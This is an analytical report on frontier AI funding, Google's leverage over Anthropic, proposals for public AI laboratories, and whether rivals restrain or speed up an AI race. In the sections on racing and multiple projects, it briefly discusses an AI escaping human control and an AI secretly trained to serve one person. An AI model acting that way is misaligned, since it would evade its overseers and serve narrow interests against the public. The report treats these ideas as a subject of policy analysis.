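|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $600 billion (February) | target for compute by 2030 | 12.0 |
| OpenAI, $856 billion (July) | planned compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 | 17.1 |
| Anthropic, $750 billion (October) | possible spending, including unsigned deals | 9.3 |
| Anthropic, $900.9 billion (November) | signed commitments to 2045 | 11.1 |
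| Anthropic, $451.6 billion (November) | the part due by the end of 2030 | 5.6 |

These multiples are a rough measure because the contracts differ in length. A company with $50 billion of annual revenue and a $500 billion commitment has a multiple of 10 however long the contract lasts. It owes $100 billion a year, twice its revenue, if the contract runs for five years, but $25 billion a year, half its revenue, if it runs for twenty.

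Yearly averages are more informative. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, or 1.3 times its annualised revenue. OpenAI's July plan averages $171 billion a year, or 3.4 times its own. But OpenAI's total is a forecast, which it can cut more easily than Anthropic can cancel contracts. Anthropic will also probably sign more contracts before 2030, which would raise its average.

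### Google's stake in Anthropic

After the flotation, Google owned 13.4 per cent of Anthropic and Amazon owned 14.6 per cent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google's shares were worth about $147 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. It had paid roughly $33 billion for them, including $10 billion in the private sale alongside the flotation.

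Amazon also has notes that it could convert into shares, raising its stake in Anthropic to 23.6 per cent. But it can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12 per cent, a limit it chose not to waive.

Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote. According to Anthropic's prospectus, these shares generally turn into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Google therefore cannot gain votes by keeping its stake. It could still push down Anthropic's share price by selling, since its holding is worth 1.8 times the shares that Anthropic and its early shareholders sold in the flotation.

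Google also promised Anthropic more money, subject to conditions. The exhibits mention $30 billion that Google can tie to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out before publishing the contract. After Google's purchase in November, $10 billion of the promise remained. That is less than 4 per cent of the money Anthropic had available after the flotation, so Google now has little influence as a source of funds and more as a supplier.

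### What Google could withhold

Google's cloud contract makes up 13 per cent of Anthropic's commitments. Adding Broadcom's leases, which also depend on Google's chips, brings the share tied to Google to about 31 per cent. Anthropic expects to buy more TPU capacity from Google in 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, which is not included in the commitments total.

Google could hinder Anthropic without breaking a contract by keeping scarce new chips for Gemini or offering them late or at a high price. It would have less power over chips that Anthropic already leases. A separate vehicle owns those in the June deal, and Google cannot simply take them back. Leasing gives Anthropic more protection than renting the same chips in Google's cloud, but Anthropic would probably still need Google's help with software and repairs.

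Anthropic can also turn to other suppliers. It rents Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia chips, and has ordered chips from AMD. But every large laboratory wants more chips, so replacing a third of Anthropic's planned supply would be slow and expensive. Moving a model to a different chip also requires engineers' time. Having several suppliers would help Anthropic survive a dispute with Google, but it could still fall behind while the dispute lasted.

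Google, Amazon and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Lichtenberg gives 44 per cent for the first nine months, which implies about 40 per cent in the third quarter. Anthropic may be growing less dependent on resellers, though one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

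If Google stopped selling Claude, customers could go to Anthropic directly or to Amazon. A less visible risk is that Google could use what it learns from selling Claude to decide what to charge the same customers for Gemini. The prospectus acknowledges that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied these partnerships before the contracts grew so large. It ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information, which its staff used for a January 2025 report. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* found that the cloud companies had acquired significant financial stakes in the laboratories, some rights to consultation and control, and some exclusive rights. The laboratories had to spend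 a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud.

The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for a laboratory to change suppliers, give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information, and affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers. The report did not conclude that any partnership had broken the law.

Anthropic's prospectus supports two of these warnings. The take-or-pay clause makes leaving Google expensive, and Google can see some of Anthropic's prices. But the amounts are now too large to fit the arrangement that the FTC described. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, almost four times what Google has invested in it, so most of the money will have to come from customers and other investors rather than from Google.

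### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI depends less on Google than on Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. Microsoft could slow OpenAI by delivering capacity late, much as Google could slow Anthropic, but doing so would put most of Microsoft's own AI revenue at risk.

OpenAI therefore passes the test of independence from Google, but its expansion depends on other companies' ability to borrow. Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure project, relies on the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Emirati investment company MGX to share the costs. If these partners could not borrow, OpenAI would get less computing power even if its own revenue were growing.

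xAI also passes, because its parent, SpaceX, has its own data centres and Google does not control them. Renting computers to Anthropic reduces xAI's dependence on outside money but leaves it with fewer machines for its own research.

### Whether a customer can be a counterweight

Anthropic is harder to judge. A sceptic can argue that it cannot counter Google while it relies on Google for chips and sales, and that it is at best a hedge for Google. Even if Anthropic wins customers from Gemini, Google earns cloud revenue and owns 13.4 per cent of Anthropic. Anthropic's minimum payments alone average about 8 per cent of Google's planned capex this year.

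However, Google would lose a great deal by acting against Anthropic. Its contract with Anthropic guarantees it $121.3 billion, up to a fifth of its cloud backlog, and its stake in the company is worth more than that. If a dispute halved Anthropic's share price, Google would lose about $74 billion on paper. The dispute would also give other cloud customers reason to worry about their own supply.

This financial interest probably prevents small acts of obstruction but may not prevent a large one. Google's own shares are worth trillions of dollars, so a 2 or 3 per cent rise in their value would make up for losing the $74 billion. If Google's managers came to believe that holding Anthropic back would decide who led in AI, they might accept the loss.

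So far Google has sold Anthropic more computing power even as Claude ranked above Gemini. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' having contractual rights is not evidence that they have used those rights to pressure Anthropic. But helping Anthropic has been profitable throughout this period, so Google has not had to choose between its income as a supplier and its position as a competitor.

Anthropic therefore only partly passes the test of independence. Google cannot shut Anthropic down, because Anthropic has other suppliers, firm contracts and enough cash to look for replacements. But Google can still affect how fast Anthropic grows, especially through the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. The cost of that capacity depends on how much Google provides, when it delivers and on what terms.

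## Government and multinational laboratories

In 2015, Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would be run as a private nonprofit. The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a government programme. It never had to attract donors or investors because the US Treasury paid for it. A laboratory funded by taxpayers could have the same advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

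A national laboratory belongs to one state, which pays the staff and sets the goals. In a multinational laboratory such as CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, member states share costs and control under a treaty. Governments can also support private companies by buying from them, lending to them or taking shares in them. Most public money for AI now goes to companies or to computers shared by many researchers, and no government runs a laboratory that makes frontier models.

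### What earlier state projects cost

The costs below are approximate and adjusted for consumer prices.

| | Cost in today's money | Share of output in the peak year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, total | $35 billion | 0.4% of US output |
| Apollo Moon programme, total | $260 billion | 0.4% of US output |
| CERN, one year | $1.6 billion | less than 0.01% of its members' output |
| Google's planned capex, 2026 | $200 billion | equal to 0.6% of US output |

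Google's capital spending this year is more than five times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project. It is also larger relative to the American economy than either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program was at its peak.

The 2018 yardstick of $46.5 billion a year is easier to reach. A state willing to spend 0.4 per cent of its output would need an economy of about $11.6 trillion. The United States, China and the European Union as a whole are large enough. Germany would raise only about $20 billion a year at that rate, so most countries would need partners.

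### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has announced far more than it has spent. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion of AI investment and said she wanted to replicate CERN's success, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. The programme, InvestAI, set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres large enough to train frontier models. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that when bidding opened in July 2026, the plan was for up to seven sites and about €30 billion, a third of it public money.

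So far the EU has committed €1 billion. Another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and participating states must at least match both sums. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for construction, and the EU's share cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. The EU has not yet chosen any sites, so the scheme has not paid for any computing power.

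Gigafactory bidders selected in early 2027 will have 18 months to start operating. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target, several months after Karpathy's decade ends.

Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry organisation, lists seven planned sites, four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, which is roughly right for Nvidia's 2025 generation, the seven sites together would have about as much computing power as Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025, but many customers would share it.

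Some of those customers could be Google's cloud business or its American competitors. Open Future points out that the tender lets global technology companies be main customers, and that the sovereignty rules may not cover the services they run there. A gigafactory could therefore meet its sales targets without supporting a European rival to Google.

A separate European plan, the European Future AI Lab, is closer to an actual laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will have over €1 billion in initial public and private funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports a computing allowance of 100 million GPU-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously,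 or around 1 per cent of the number Anthropic was using in December 2025, if the chips are similar.

### Public computers in Europe, America and Britain

Governments have had more success with supercomputers. The table compares the money committed to some of the largest public projects with Google's planned capex of about $548 million a day.

| Project | Money committed | Money spent | AI chips running by late 2026 | Equivalent in Google's capex |
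|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | $1.1 billion from the EU | none | none | 2 days |
| European Future AI Lab | over $1.1 billion | not disclosed | none of its own | 2 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | about $0.6 billion | most of it | about 24,000 | 1 day |
| El Capitan, United States | about $0.6 billion | most of it | about 44,500 | 1 day |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | about $0.3 billion | most of it | about 5,400 | 13 hours |

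JUPITER was the world's fifth most powerful supercomputer in November, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). It serves scientists in many fields, while El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons. Neither government could give a whole machine to an AI laboratory without taking it from its current users.

In 2023, a US federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computing power. Congress did not provide that sum, and the pilot that began in 2024 relied partly on contributions from companies, including Google. In October 2025, the Department of Energy announced plans to build a much larger machine, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold between 2025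 and 2030, which would still leave it with far less than a leading laboratory uses today.

### Chinese state money and Gulf funds

China is the only country whose government may already spend enough on AI to meet the 2018 yardstick. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put Chinese spending on AI infrastructure at nearly $100 billion in 2025 in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. The Bank of America forecast behind that figure attributed up to $56 billion of it to government. Both figures are forecasts, and official accounts do not give a total.

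Much of the money goes to companies through investment funds. The third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan of registered capital, about $47 billion, or 12 weeks of Google's capital spending. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan followed in 2025. Shareholders pay in this capital over years, and the funds do not publish how much has reached AI companies. City governments have also invested in laboratories, including Z.ai. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites an estimate of $12.4 billion for private Chinese AI investment in 2025 but cautions that the estimate leaves out much state-directed funding.

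This support has helped Chinese laboratories stay within months of the frontier, but no single laboratory controls all the money. The state also has to pay for a domestic chip industry, because American export controls restrict what it can buy. A dollar of Chinese spending therefore probably produces less computing power than a dollar of Google's.

The Gulf states have mostly invested in laboratories elsewhere. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund in Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's fund owns Humain, which is building data centres. A sovereign fund with $1 trillion could provide $46.5 billion a year from a return of less than 5 per cent, without tax money. But it would need American permission to buy the best chips. In November 2025 the American government allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia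 chips each, a small fraction of what a frontier laboratory uses.

### Proposals for a shared laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a "CERN for AI" costing €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. The upper figure is about $13 billion a year, or 29 per cent of the 2018 yardstick.

Abecassis and colleagues want "bridge powers", countries with AI skills but too little money to compete alone, to pool their computers, researchers and data. Members would contribute in proportion to their means, as at CERN, and receive rights to use the models accordingly. Appointed leaders would run the laboratory under the members' oversight. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading computing cluster to cost $20.6 billion by 2028 and argue that a partnership could come close to the frontier without matching American spending. The progress of Chinese laboratories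 gives this argument some support, but they got close by following others, while the partnership is meant to reduce dependence on the leaders.

Leicht's *The Moonshot* puts the cost much higher, at about $500 billion over four years. He wrote it in June 2026, after the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, and assumes that allies can no longer count on access to American models.

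| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and their data centres | $275 billion to $300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and industry on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Renting computers and taking over public ones at the start | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Energy | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

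Leicht puts the cost at $125 billion a year, nearly three times the 2018 yardstick and about 60 per cent of Google's current capex, but warns that his numbers might be off by a lot. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, whose treasuries would pay most of the cost and own the company. This would take about half a per cent of their combined output every year, slightly more than the share of US output that Apollo took in its peak year. The founders would run the laboratory like a private company, and a senior official from each member state would deal with that state's government.

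### Six obstacles

Governments budget too slowly for a field in which models go out of date within months. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, moved the deadline for the medium-sized gigafactories to February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Leicht proposes that members hand over most of the money at the start, on terms that stop them taking it back. But parliaments can act quickly when they want to. Germany changed its constitution in March 2025, within weeks of an election, to allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund.

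Procurement rules cause further delay. The EU will choose its gigafactories two years after von der Leyen's announcement. Supporters can reply that the state is buying a service and leaving construction to industry, which builds faster. Leicht also points to the liquefied gas terminals that Germany built within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. These examples make a fast public project believable, but Germany made both of its decisions in an emergency that voters could see.

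Public pay scales cannot compete with packages worth millions. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a mission and good salaries will attract people. They calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who emigrated long ago and may not want to return. Leicht would pay more. His budget of $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff works out at $3.3 million per person a year, about two and a half times Anthropic's average compensation. A government could afford this within a $500 billion project, though it would have to justify such salaries to its nurses and teachers.

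Money may not be enough to get chips. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* projects that AI chips will take 90 per cent of 3-nanometre output in 2027 at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. Nvidia and the large cloud companies already hold multi-year contracts with TSMC. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI gigafactories call open until 12 November*, but such letters do not normally guarantee delivery. Washington could also block the sales.

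Leicht replies that members would threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that print advanced chips if the United States cut them off. He calls this highly risky, since it would use up Europe's best bargaining tool on a single project. Buying Google's TPUs would reduce the dependence on Nvidia, but the laboratory would then fail the test of independence.

A laboratory with many owners would find it harder to keep secrets. CERN publishes its results, whereas AI companies protect their methods as trade secrets. If a public laboratory published everything, Google could use the work for free, as Karpathy warned in 2018. Abecassis and colleagues propose sharing findings among members and writing rules for jointly developed secrets, while Leicht proposes that national security services protect the project. Neither arrangement would prevent all leaks. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan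 Project despite its military security.

The members must also agree with one another. A Commission source told Science|Business that EU states would find it difficult to accept a single location for such a laboratory. Similarly, a state's pledge of gigafactory money lapses if no site in that country wins, according to EuroHPC JU's answers to bidders. Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core sites instead of one, which would satisfy more governments but split the staff. Leicht would make any country that left forfeit its shares, but he still doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because the United States could offer each of them a better bilateral deal.

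### What a state would have to decide by 2028

The United States could meet the 2018 yardstick by spending about 0.15 per cent of its output, and the EU or China by spending a little over 0.2 per cent. Time is a tighter limit than money, because a data centre begun now might not open before 31 January 2028. A state would therefore have to rent or buy computers that already exist. Three deals the size of Anthropic's for Colossus 1 would cost $45 billion a year, nearly as much as the yardstick.

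The US government has the best chance of matching Google. Congress could approve the money in a single bill, and the Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, which would largely solve the chip supply problem. China could concentrate its existing spending in one organisation, but it could not easily obtain enough advanced chips.

Europe would have to move faster than it ever has on such a project. CERN's convention took effect 15 months after its founders signed it in July 1953. At that pace, a treaty signed today would take effect in March 2028. Joint borrowing might be slightly quicker. EU leaders agreed on a €750 billion pandemic recovery fund in July 2020, and its main programme made its first payments just over a year later.

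In each case, by about the middle of 2027, a government or group of governments would have to give one laboratory roughly $50 billion for its first year, promise similar sums afterwards, and exempt it from normal rules on purchasing and pay. Matching Google's present capital spending would take four times as much, a larger share of output than the United States ever spent on Apollo. Leicht, who worked out what a serious attempt would cost, does not expect any cabinet to agree to it.

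## Whether a rival restrains Google or speeds up a race

OpenAI is on course to spend more on compute this year than Google spent on all its capital expenditure and research in 2018. A rival of that size could restrain Google, leave its behaviour unchanged, or push it to take risks sooner than it otherwise would.

### How a competitor can limit a leader

Customers who dislike Google's prices or terms can buy Claude or GPT instead. This gives Google a strong reason to keep Gemini cheap and useful, but a weaker reason to make it safe for people who aren't its customers. A business choosing a coding assistant gains little by paying extra for a precaution that mainly protects other people.

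Staff can also leave, and a rival gives them somewhere to continue the same work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons.

The Pentagon then turned to other companies, including Palantir, to continue Maven. Because it had other suppliers, the American government did not depend on Google, and Google's refusal did not stop the work. Competition therefore weakened the one restraint that Google's staff had managed to impose.

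When several developers have advanced systems, outsiders can compare them. If Gemini began to favour Google's products or a political party in its answers, people could notice by asking Claude the same questions. If only one advanced system existed, they would have nothing to compare it with.

### Two theories of counterbalancing

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that strong buyers and suppliers often restrain big companies better than competitors do. He called this countervailing power. The retailer Sears, Roebuck was large enough to buy tyres from Goodyear well below the usual price. OpenAI is not a countervailing power to Google in Galbraith's sense, because it sells the same thing. Google's researchers fit his description better, and so does Anthropic as a customer for Google's chips.

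However, Galbraith thought that countervailing power fails when demand exceeds supply, because a seller who can sell everything has no need to bargain. Demand for AI computing power exceeds supply in 2026. The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that two powerful parties might divide the profits and leave the public no better off. Google and Anthropic could do this too, because Google rents computing power to Anthropic and owns shares in it, so it profits from Anthropic's growth.

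Balance-of-power theory comes from the study of states. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to join the weaker side against whichever power threatens to dominate, because no higher authority protects them. Musk's word "counterweight" suggests something similar, but customers, researchers and investors mostly gather around whoever has the best model. Unlike states, AI companies are also subject to governments that can tax, regulate or break them up.

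The theory fits deterrence worst. A state can discourage another from attacking because its army can strike back. Anthropic has no comparable way to stop Google from releasing a dangerous model. If that model helped someone make a virus, a more careful company's model might help doctors respond, but it would not undo the release.

### The race objection

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court records emailed Musk to warn that giving AI away might increase the danger. The email linked to *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, and Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Alexander imagined a race between Dr Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could escape human control, and Dr Amoral, who does not care.

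1. Dr Good spends years testing an AI before switching it on, and Dr Amoral spends none.
2. Dr Amoral therefore wins any fair race.
3. Dr Good can win only with an unfair advantage, such as employing nearly all the best researchers.
4. If Dr Good publishes each discovery, Dr Amoral can use it at once and the advantage disappears.
5. If AI then jumps from weak to superhuman within weeks, nobody has time to correct Dr Amoral's mistakes.

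Sutskever replied that OpenAI could publish less as it got closer to building such an AI. This addressed the fourth step but not the race itself, which Alexander had also worried about. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up, and he thought OpenAI looked like a desperate move by careful people who feared being overtaken.

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applied the objection to OpenAI. It argued that having a credible close competitor made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been on its own, and that OpenAI's published results made it easier for further competitors to appear.

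### A model in which another competitor raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the objection mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score (ability minus s) wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

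A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse ÷ μ. The extra danger costs it only ε ÷ n, because its precautions matter only if it wins, and it wins one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

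s = μ ÷ (en), so the probability of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (en)

This holds when μ is smaller than en. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

When μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. If a third team joins, any team that lowers its safety from 0.50 to 0.49 gains about 0.005 from the better chance of winning and loses about 0.003 from the extra danger. All three therefore keep cutting until safety reaches one third. The probability of disaster rises to 67 per cent, even though no team has become more reckless by temperament.

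The formulas give different answers under other conditions.

| What the teams know | μ | e | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Nobody's ability | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% |
| Everybody's ability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| Only their own ability | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

In the last row, adding another team makes the race safer. A high μ means that ability counts for much more than cutting corners, so only weak teams take risks, and with three teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one. But real laboratories publish test scores with every release, so they know a good deal about one another. Their situation is closer to the third row, where the danger is higher.

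Armstrong and colleagues described their model as simplified. It has one race with one winner, and precautions only slow a team down. In practice, Google and its rivals release several models a year, and a company whose model causes a scandal can lose customers before the next one. In the model, any safe AI is a success, whatever its owner does with it, and a team with no competitors has no reason to cut safety, so it poses no risk. Because racing is the only source of harm in the model, it cannot show any benefit from a first rival to Google.

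### The case for having several projects

A company that alone controlled the most powerful AI could use it to take political power. This danger is central to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), in which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether Western governments should merge their countries' AGI efforts into one.

They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since governments could also reduce it through regulation. A merger might also prompt China to speed up. They weigh this uncertain gain against several ways a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing. Someone could more easily train the project's AI to secretly serve one person. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones.

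Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that a government could build checks and balances into a single project. But a company with competitors has to share its technology to survive, while a monopoly shares it only as long as its rules require it, and it could abandon those rules once it was powerful. Their best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good, though they call the question very unclear. Their argument is about merging existing projects, so it gives less support to starting a new one, as OpenAI's founders did in 2015.

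Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes in effect a world government. It also describes a milder one in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

Much of the disagreement is over how fast powerful AI will develop. If it develops over years, a rival a few months behind Google can still expose abuses, sell an alternative and help others defend themselves. If the decisive step takes weeks, the same rival arrives too late to restrain the winner and will mainly have made it hurry. Alexander similarly wrote in 2015 that giving everyone their own AI would be no use after a sudden jump.

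Defenders of the rivals also argue that the race would happen without them. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley supposed that things had an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic developed AI quickly and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else did. On those numbers, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But Google and OpenAI can make the same argument about themselves. If each company believes that it is the most careful, none of them will stop, even though at most one of them can be right.

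### What Google did after ChatGPT

Google demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but had not released it widely when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff soon afterward that Google had to be more cautious than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose, CNBC reported.

This caution did not last long. The New York Times reported in December that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 it described an internal plan to show more than 20 new AI products that year, "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept and create a "green lane" for faster approval. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in Britain and the United States on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it.

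According to The Washington Post, Dean told researchers in February 2023 that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind that April, and moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind in October 2024. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later.

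In February 2025 Google dropped the promise on weapons that its employees had won in 2018 through the Maven protest. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They meant competition between countries rather than with OpenAI, but they still gave a race as a reason for dropping the promise.

OpenAI did restrain Google in one sense, because Google could no longer decide alone when the public would get this technology. But this only limited Google's freedom to wait. Google might have sped up anyway as its models improved, although the timing makes ChatGPT by far the most likely cause. People who favour early release can reply that it let the public and governments learn about chatbots while the models were still fairly weak. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety within a year of ChatGPT's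 launch.

### Whether safety practices spread too

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that rivals can also pull one another towards caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

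The spread of safety frameworks fits his account. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But governments were also pressing for such frameworks, so imitation may explain only part of their spread. Days after Google's framework appeared, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish theirs.

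Companies can also loosen their rules in response to one another. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A careless competitor could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its standards, much as the race model predicts.

Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that is a bad trade. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws others into both a safety race and a capability race, and that its safety standards are still far too low. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can spread good practices from second place.

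Many people inside the laboratories think competition makes it hard to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. One signatory, Sutskever, had helped start OpenAI as a rival to Google.

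### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei had believed in a race to the top since Anthropic's beginning, but by September he was calling for slower progress himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on its risks needed time to keep up.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the news for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, no security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six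 weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead through the six-week delay, but the delay slows the technology very little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how fast AI will develop, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher than his model's. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

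Anthropic has made a smaller-sounding promise that could matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own AI capabilities research. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the coming acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has also proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but a 60-day wait would gain about four months, compared with the "extra year or two" that he hoped slower development might provide.

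These estimates depend on a forecasting model that nobody has been able to test against the events it predicts. Outsiders also cannot easily check the announcement. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway.

The race model suggests why a company with a lead would be the one to delay. When every team knows the others' abilities, the best team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so it takes more precautions when its lead is larger. The model also suggests that Anthropic would find the next delay harder if Google or OpenAI used this one to catch up. It is too early to tell whether either will copy the delay.

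### Who checks the counterweight

A rival strong enough to restrain Google could become a danger itself. OpenAI's founders disagreed about this in September 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. He expected a board of 12 or 16 people. With 16, he would appoint four, and he called that quarter of the votes his minimum comfort level.

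A week later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the arrangement left him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had assured them that he did not want this. They pointed out that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he claimed to hate the job. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose.

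In the same email, they told Altman they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected with his political goals. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and the discussions were over.

Sutskever and Brockman also admitted in the email that they had not pressed Musk about control because they were thinking about what their shares might be worth in two or three years. A similar financial motive may help explain why nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave when Sutskever and three other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. The staff were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt, though many were also loyal to Altman. Sutskever changed sides within days, lost his seat on the board and left the company the following May.

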